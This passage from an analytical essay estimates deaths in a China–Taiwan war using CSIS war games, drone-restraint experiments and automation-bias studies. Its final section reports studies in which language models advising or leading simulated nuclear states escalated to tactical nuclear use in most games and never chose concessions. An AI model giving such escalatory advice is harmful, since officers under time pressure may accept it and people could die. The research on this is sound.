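At that rate, 25-missile salvos would average one hit for every two salvos. Cancian and colleagues then gave each side a 5 percent chance of a gross error and converted the odds into a table for a 20-sided die. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 means one, 14 to 17 means two, 18 or 19 means three, and 20 destroys the whole group of ships. On average, 7.4 percent of the missiles hit, and rolls of 20 account for more than two fifths of those hits.

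In the demonstration, 24 Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles, counted as four salvos, at three American warships. Dice rolls of 13, 3, 15 and 2 give three hits, one on each ship, and put all three out of action. The ships had a less than 1 percent chance (0.3⁴) of escaping all four salvos without a hit, even though their interceptors stop 91 percent of the missiles they engage.

### Losses in the game

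In the base case, Cancian and colleagues used the most likely value for each assumption. Taiwan resists, the United States joins the war at once and flies from its bases in Japan, and Japan fights if China attacks its territory. China failed in all three runs of the base case, twice within about ten days. Of the other runs, two used assumptions that favoured the defenders and 19 used assumptions that favoured China. The table gives average losses, leaving out the most extreme of those 19.

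| | Base case | Favouring China | Favouring the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aircraft | 270 | 484 | 200 |
| Japanese aircraft | 112 | 161 | 90 |
| Chinese aircraft | 155 | 327 | 18 |
| American ships | 17 | 14 | 8 |
| Japanese ships | 26 | 14 | 16 |
| Chinese ships | 138 | 113 | 129 |
| Days of fighting | 14 | 21 | 7 |

American ship losses in each base-case run included two aircraft carriers. Asia Times puts American personnel losses at 6,960, including 3,200 killed. Responsible Statecraft (2023) notes that the number killed is nearly half the American death toll from two decades of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

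In the war games, China suffered about 7,000 casualties in ground combat, and Cancian and colleagues assumed that a third of them died. Another 15,000 soldiers were lost at sea, and half of them died, which brings the total to about 9,800 dead. China's 52,000 casualties also include the 30,000 or so survivors on Taiwan, most of whom would probably have become prisoners, so the casualty total is more than five times the number of dead. Taiwan's army had about 3,500 casualties, of whom roughly 1,200 died.

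The Chinese breakdown lists soldiers but not the crews of the 52 large warships that sank with the landing ships. If each warship carried 200 sailors and half of them died, that would add 5,200 deaths. Cancian and colleagues also did not estimate how many civilians would die.

### The assumptions that matter most

The result changed most when the United States stayed out or Japan refused to let American aircraft use its bases. In the single run in which Taiwan fought alone, Chinese troops took Taipei after ten weeks. About 23,000 Chinese and 28,000 Taiwanese soldiers died on the ground, compared with about 14,000 American, Chinese and Taiwanese deaths in the base case. Fewer people died each day, about 730 compared with 1,000, but the war lasted five times as long. American intervention therefore saved lives in the game by shortening the war. Cancian and colleagues acknowledge that in reality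 Taiwan might surrender early if it were alone. American intervention could then increase the number of deaths.

Another important assumption was whether an American cruise missile, the JASSM-ER, could hit moving ships, which was unclear. The United States was expected to have about 3,650 of them in 2026, but only about 450 of the LRASM, a related missile designed to hit moving ships. American players used up all their LRASMs within a week in every base-case run. When the JASSM-ER could not hit ships, China's landing fleet survived longer and more troops got ashore. Ground casualties rose from 7,000 to 17,000 for China and from 3,500 to 22,000 for Taiwan, although most of these runs also included other assumptions that helped China. The comparison supports the argument that precision can save lives, because the accurate missiles ended the invasion before the armies fully met.

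Better American pilots and fighters made little difference, because Chinese missiles destroyed about 90 percent of the lost American and allied aircraft on the ground. Spreading aircraft among civilian airports and building more concrete shelters helped more. Losses also depended on the players' choices. Across the runs that favoured China, the United States lost between 90 and 774 aircraft. The two teams that rushed most aggressively to forward bases lost 774 and 750, while the most cautious team lost 392. Forecasts of American losses therefore depend partly on assumptions about how American commanders would behave.

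### 100,000 dead or 100,000 casualties?

A higher figure comes from *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, released in January 2026. In its scenario of a major war, China invades, fights for several months and withdraws after "losing roughly 100,000 personnel". Taiwan has about 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties. The United States loses 5,000 military personnel and 1,000 civilians, and Japan loses 1,000 military personnel and 500 civilians.

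News reports differ on whether the 100,000 are deaths or casualties. Focus Taiwan's *China would suffer 100,000 fatalities in Taiwan invasion* (2026) and the Taipei Times (2026) report deaths, while Su and Hiciano's *100,000 Chinese Casualties if Beijing Attacked Taiwan, Says US Think Tank* reports casualties. The scenario's wording supports casualties. Its editor, Bonnie Glaser, uses "killed" for the few dozen deaths in a smaller conflict but not for the major war. A summary by the study's organisers, Foreign Policy's *A Failed Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Would Be Disastrous for Xi Jinping* (2026), also refers to "many tens of thousands of casualties". However, Focus Taiwan attributes the figure of up to 100,000 killed to one of the authors, Zack Cooper, so the contributors may have read the shared number differently.

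If the 100,000 are casualties rather than deaths, they might include only 25,000 to 50,000 dead. Either way, the number is an assumption. Glaser gave the authors the figures so that they could all study the consequences of the same war, and she says the scenarios are not meant to show how a conflict would play out. The number is still plausible, since China suffered 52,000 casualties in two weeks in the base case of the CSIS war game.

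### A blockade instead of an invasion

China could also try to force Taiwan to submit by cutting off its shipping. Small Wars Journal's *Lights Out?* (2025) summarises a newer CSIS game of this scenario, which the same three researchers ran 26 times. In the opening moves described at CSIS's *Report Launch*, Chinese coast guard and militia vessels board and seize merchant ships bound for Taiwan.

Estimates of a blockade's death toll depend on whether it escalates. In the German Marshall Fund's smaller conflict scenario, China tries to close Taiwan's main ports for several weeks. American warships escort merchant ships through without incident, both sides back down, and only dozens of people die. If China fired on the escorts, the convoys would face missile salvos like the one in the CSIS demonstration.

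A long blockade could also kill people even if no one fired a shot. Taiwan has 23 million people and imports nearly all of its fuel. If 17,000 people die there in an ordinary month, and power cuts and medicine shortages raised that number by 10 percent for six months, about 10,000 more people would die. That is around eight times the number of Taiwanese soldiers killed in the invasion game's base case.

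### Why the toll might be lower than in past great-power wars

The Second World War killed more than 7,000 soldiers a day on average. The 1,000 a day in the CSIS base case is lower mainly because far fewer people are exposed. The Allies landed 90,000 troops in Normandy on the first day, while Cancian and colleagues estimate that China could land about 8,000 on Taiwan. Ships, submarines, aircraft and missiles do most of the fighting. A destroyer has a few hundred people on board, and a jet destroyed by a missile on the ground usually has nobody in it.

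Unmanned weapons could reduce exposure further. In a 2020 simulation by the US Air Force and the RAND research institute, swarms of autonomous drones were potentially decisive against an invasion, according to Asia Times. American losses were still so heavy that Asia Times called the result a Pyrrhic victory.

### Why it might be higher

Troop ships put many people at risk from a single missile. About three quarters of the Chinese soldiers who died in the base case died at sea. In the game, 15,000 soldiers were lost at sea and 86 landing ships were sunk. That is only about 170 soldiers per ship, so many of the ships must have been empty or nearly empty. If each had carried 500 soldiers, 43,000 would have been lost and about 21,500 of them killed.

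Defense Priorities' *Target Taiwan* (2025) argues that China would tolerate heavy casualties and cross in helicopters and many small civilian boats that sink easily when hit. The CSIS team doubted that such boats could land an army. They cite a beach at Gallipoli in 1915, where 2,500 British troops came ashore from rowing boats and a converted cargo ship and suffered 70 percent casualties. Even a failed landing could kill a great many people, so the CSIS base case may underestimate Chinese deaths if China's leaders are less cautious than the war game's players were.

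Civilians would be in danger wherever the armies fought over a port. In 21 of the 24 runs of the war game, China landed in the south, where Taiwan's defences were weaker, and then had to fight for ports and large cities such as Tainan and Kaohsiung. Fighting in cities can kill many civilians even when the attacker has guided bombs, as it did in Mosul. Almost all the Chinese teams also bombed roads and bridges to slow Taiwanese reinforcements, and a few Taiwanese players wrecked their own ports to keep China from using them. This damage would make it hard to bring in food and medicine even after the fighting stopped.

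The effect of running out of missiles is harder to predict. Cancian and colleagues expected attacks on ships to become less deadly once China had used its best anti-ship missiles, which it often did early. But a side without long-range missiles must send aircraft closer to the enemy, and both sides may have too few missiles left to finish the war. Most of the runs that favoured China ended in a stalemate that could have lasted many more months.

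### Nuclear escalation

A nuclear exchange could kill far more people than all the other causes combined. The designers of the invasion game excluded nuclear weapons (Breaking Defense, 2022), but a later CSIS game included them (report reproduced in The Republic of Agora, 2024). Three of its 15 outcomes were a strategic nuclear exchange with millions of casualties. Five were a Chinese withdrawal, five were a ceasefire that left China holding part of Taiwan, one was a return to the prewar situation, and one was inconclusive.

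Three of the 15 games ended in nuclear war, but the real risk could be far from 20 percent. Even if the games were random draws from possible wars, 15 are so few that the result would be compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. The games were not random either, because the designers chose the situations and the players knew that nobody would die. But even a much smaller risk could account for most of the expected deaths. If a conventional war killed 50,000 people, and there was a 1 in 100 chance of an exchange that killed 10 million, the nuclear risk would add 100,000 expected deaths. Rare extreme wars can also account for most of the deaths in the historical record.

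Precision weapons may raise or lower the risk of escalation. American teams attacked Chinese air bases in half of the runs that favoured China, destroying between 66 and 748 aircraft each time. Such strikes protect American and Taiwanese forces, but a president might forbid them because they hit the territory of a nuclear power. Players thought escalation was least likely when accurate missiles sank the Chinese fleet within days, because China then had few troops ashore to rescue. However, a leader facing such a sudden, humiliating defeat might still escalate.

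### Checking the games against real wars

Missiles often do worse in war than in tests. The US Air Force expected its AIM-9J air-to-air missile to hit 92 percent of the time in Vietnam, but it hit 13 percent of the time. In attacks on alert, defended warships since 1967, 34 of 124 anti-ship missiles hit, or 27 percent. The base case of Cancian and colleagues' war game used a rate of 7.4 percent for supersonic missiles. Raising the rate to 25 percent gave a salvo of 25 about six hits instead of two. The higher rate hurt China more, because it had more ships exposed.

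Cancian and colleagues also wrote that there was no precedent for massed precision attacks with ballistic missiles on defended targets, but Ukraine and Israel have since faced such attacks. Israel stopped about 86 to 90 percent of ballistic missiles, close to the 91 percent that the CSIS team assumed for ships firing pairs of interceptors. Ukraine stopped less than a tenth in the autumn of 2026, when it was short of interceptors. The team also assumed that American missiles stored around the world would be available, but the war with Iran has since consumed as much as half of the American stock of some types.

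The games' short duration is a bigger problem. Three or four weeks cover the most intense air and naval fighting, but Cancian and colleagues expected the heaviest ground fighting to come later. A four-week game of the war in Ukraine would have missed almost all the Russian deaths. Even if as many as 15,000 Russian soldiers died in the first four weeks, that is only 2 to 2.5 percent of the 611,000 to 720,000 whom Russian journalists estimate had died by September 2026. The error would probably be smaller for Taiwan, because an invading army that loses its supply ships cannot fight on an island for years. But if China captured a working port, or kept up a blockade after a failed landing, the war could last far longer than any of these games.

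The game's daily losses look more reasonable. In the run where Taiwan fought alone, its army suffered 85,000 casualties in 70 days, about half its strength, or roughly 0.7 percent a day. That is about twice the Russian rate in November 2026 and less than half the rate for attackers in the Second World War. However, the CSIS team may have set the share of casualties who die too low. It assumed that a third of ground casualties were killed, and its list of ground units includes infantry, tanks, artillery and attack helicopters but not short-range drones. If 60 percent died, as some estimates suggest for Russian casualties in 2026, the 155,000 casualties in that run would include 93,000 dead instead of 51,000.

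Forecasts of earlier wars have been wrong in both directions. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties, far more than occurred, because they assumed that Iraqi troops would fight as well as Soviet ones. In early 2022 many analysts overestimated the Russian army and expected it to win quickly. The CSIS team assumed that China's military, which has not fought a major war since 1979, could unload troops as fast as American forces did in 1944 and 1945. If unloading takes longer, the invasion might fail sooner and kill fewer people, unless China's leaders keep sending troops. War game designers could test this by letting some runs continue until one side agreed to a ceasefire. They could also count civilians and ships' crews as carefully as they now count aircraft.

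## Experiments on readiness to fight and trust in machine advice

The Taiwan games begin once China has attacked, so they cannot show whether new weapons make an attack more likely. Political scientists study this with experiments in which they describe a crisis to two groups, changing one detail between them, such as whether a lost aircraft had a crew, and compare the answers. Other experiments measure how often people accept a computer's wrong identification of a target, which affects the daily risk during a war.

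### Easier to start or easier to contain

The argument that low-risk weapons make war more likely assumes that a government uses force when it expects to gain more than it loses. Soldiers' deaths are a large part of the loss, because they can turn the public against the leaders who sent them. Suppose a government values some aim at 100 points and has a 60 percent chance of achieving it by force, so its expected gain is 60. If it counts the likely deaths of its soldiers as a loss of 80, it stays at peace. If drones reduce that loss to 40, it attacks.

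*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay on unmanned war, argues that wars fought with machines will also be "harder to finish". It cites General Matthew Ridgway, who warned in the 1950s against relying on aircraft and ships to win cheaply, because the situation on the ground could deteriorate until only large numbers of infantry could restore control. A leader might therefore start a war expecting not to risk soldiers and end up sending them anyway.

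Drones protect only the soldiers they replace. If the enemy can fire missiles at the attacker's cities, much of the danger to the attacker remains. The argument that drones make states readier to fight should therefore apply best when a strong state attacks a weak one, as in the American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. Great powers can hit each other's cities, and their wars account for most recorded war deaths. More small wars would add relatively little to the expected death toll unless some of them drew in great powers.

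In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that governments find it easier not to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the death of a crew. Losing a machine causes less anger and less pressure to destroy the enemy's air defences, and leaves no prisoner or body to bring home. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint". Restraint after the first shot is compatible with more frequent clashes, and in *Game of Drones*, an earlier account of the work, he expected drones to make clashes more frequent but less intense.

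Nobody has measured the numbers that determine which effect is larger. Suppose a country loses one manned reconnaissance aircraft per decade near a rival's border, and the loss has a 10 percent chance of starting a war. If it sends drones instead and loses four, and each loss has a 2 percent chance of starting a war, the risk over the decade falls to about 8 percent. If it loses six, the risk rises to about 11 percent.

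### The loss of a drone and the loss of a crew

To test his theory, Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between the fictional countries of Dakastan, an American ally, and neighbouring Katunia. A Katunian missile had brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a manned MC-12 and that all four of its crew had died.

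| Recommendation | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to recover the wreckage or the bodies | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, shows of force or similar steps in place of strikes | 4 | 0 |

Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

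Seven teams is a very small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of giving the manned aircraft to exactly those three. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a manned aircraft, even when the enemy had captured the pilot or the Americans had rescued him.

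Players may take more risks in a game than in a real crisis, because nobody dies. That affects both groups, so the difference between them is more reliable than the number of strikes each recommended. A bigger limitation is that the players were military planners, whereas presidents and prime ministers decide on war and worry more about voters. The games also involved only one unarmed drone. One of the teams that lost it threatened military retaliation if Katunia attacked again, so teams might not stay restrained after repeated losses. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another war game were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone, which would make shootdowns more common. Restraint over a lost drone is also weak evidence of how a government would respond if an armed drone killed its citizens.

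### Real incidents

Several real cases fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board. By contrast, after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force.

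The two Turkish incidents are the best comparison, because they involved the same two governments a month apart. But the second was also a repeat, so it might have provoked a stronger reaction whatever Turkey had shot down. All these cases come from a researcher who was illustrating his own theory and may not have looked as hard for exceptions.

The evidence that drones lead to more frequent use of force is also only suggestive. American drone strikes increased under Obama, which fits the argument, but drones had also become more available and American priorities had changed. The two largest recent wars are mixed evidence. Fear of losing soldiers did not stop Russia from sending about 150,000 troops into Ukraine in 2022. The American war on Iran in 2026 began with strikes from a distance, as the argument predicts, but nobody can say whether Washington would have attacked without that option.

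A statistical test could use the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, in which confrontations between states are graded by how much force each side used. Researchers could compare what happened after states lost drones with what happened after they lost manned aircraft. They could also test whether states that acquired armed drones then entered more disputes than similar states without them. States that expect to fight are more likely to buy drones, so this second comparison would overstate the effect of drones. Lin-Greenberg explains that drones' short history provides few cases and that governments keep much of the data secret.

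### What the public accepts

Leaders may also hesitate because they expect the public to object to civilian deaths. *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh, 2015) describes two survey experiments. In the first, support for using force fell more when people read that civilians might die than when they read that soldiers might die or the mission might fail. In the second, everyone read about an attack with the same outcome, but people who had read about precision weapons were less tolerant of the civilian deaths than those who had read about other weapons. Walsh attributes this to people expecting more of accurate weapons.

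If this also holds outside surveys, the argument that precision weapons make war politically easy is partly wrong. A government that promises a clean war loses more support when a bomb hits a school. But this happens only if voters learn about the deaths and can punish the government, and only after the war has begun. A leader who believes the promise may start the war anyway. Autocrats, such as those who ran the air war in Yemen, face less of this pressure.

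People are more accepting of automated weapons than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, and each group ranged from AI that advises people to AI that acts alone.

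In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses, and the least popular use was a system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. Still, its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Software that identifies targets for air strikes, as Maven does, was more popular than the autonomous system in all nine countries.

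Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. This objection hardly predicted their average rating of the six uses, although people who objected rated the fully autonomous system lower. The best predictor was how good they thought AI was for society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force.

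These ratings do not measure readiness to go to war. The fully autonomous system in the question was also defensive, and people would probably have rated an attacking swarm lower. But the results suggest that public opinion would do little to restrain the use of AI to select targets as long as a person formally approves each strike.

### Checking a machine's identification

That approval protects people only if the person notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Either mistake can cause deaths. In 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

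In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

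Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affected the results. People with the least knowledge of and experience with AI changed their answers after 20 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. These figures include both good and bad decisions, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

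*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the 702 people in an earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the same task as the survey group in May 2025. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to answer correctly, cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the survey group 9.0 percent, counting the roughly half of rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the survey group about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

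Even these rates overstate how well the human check works, because they leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The practice rounds give a rough idea of how many did. The last row is the first row minus the second, assuming that people were as accurate under time pressure as in practice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds, without advice | 77% | 52% |
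| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Wrong AI identifications that a person would catch | about 69% | about 34% |

On this estimate, a cadet would let through nearly a third of the AI's mistakes, and a member of the public about two thirds. Members of the public scored little better in practice than they would have by guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

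Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. This probably overstates algorithm aversion. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The 45 percent therefore seems to include many people who were already right when the AI agreed with them, and so had no reason to change their answers.

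Training may explain the cadets' better results, but so may the fact that they took the test three years after the public and had chosen a military career. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested, which is sensible, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. They were students, and officers with years of experience might behave differently. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko that included American military personnel, who trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how the military should use and oversee it. These surveys record opinions and don't test whether people would catch a wrong target.

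Checking real targets is harder than this task in at least two ways. The cadets gave their own answer before they heard the AI's, and they could see the evidence themselves. The Israeli officers who described Lavender started from the machine's answer, and one spent only seconds on each name. An officer who approved the strike on the school in Minab may have had only the same old images as the software. These officers were probably less likely than the cadets to catch a mistake.

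More accurate software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system misidentifies 10 targets in 100 and its users catch 70 percent of the errors, so three get through. A better system misidentifies only four, but its users come to trust it and catch only 35 percent of the errors. Then 2.6 errors get through, instead of the 1.2 that would have if users had still caught 70 percent.

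### Language models in nuclear crises

Armed forces are also starting to use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to analyse intelligence and suggest courses of action. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the person who decides. Researchers have therefore put models in charge of countries in simulated crises.

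In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run games between eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model escalated at first and made sudden, unpredictable jumps in escalation, some of them nuclear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

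Newer models went much further in a harsher game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions, then secretly chose an action, which could be different, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

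| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while a strategic attack would hit the enemy's homeland. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options that involved making concessions, even when it was losing. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

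Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. The scenarios differed in other ways, so Payne cannot attribute the whole change to time pressure. The rules also encouraged aggression, because a player won by gaining territory or knocking out its opponent, and every game had a winner. Human players might have escalated under the same rules, but Payne ran no games with them. He notes that Lamparth and colleagues had earlier found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

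*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test and found far less nuclear use. It put written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using them in less than 2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons.

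Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of such games. Payne observed 64 to 86 percent, and the rest of the gap probably comes from his rules, an opponent who also escalated, and differences between models.

The models' advice in the benchmark was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent of those prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models also chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable,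 since states have different nuclear doctrines.

Jensen and colleagues did not put the scenarios to human experts, so nobody can tell whether 8 to 23 percent is high. Their questions also left out options a real adviser might suggest, such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and the makers of several have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

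The danger would be greatest if a model gave aggressive advice and a tired officer accepted it. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the security think tank IST, 62 percent of 42 experts on nuclear and similar weapons put automation bias under time pressure among their top three nuclear risks. Researchers could test for this bias by giving serving officers the same crisis with different advice. Each officer would get a model's recommendation to escalate, a model's recommendation to hold back, or the same advice attributed to a human colleague. Researchers could also vary the time available to see whether a short deadline makes officers more likely to follow the model.
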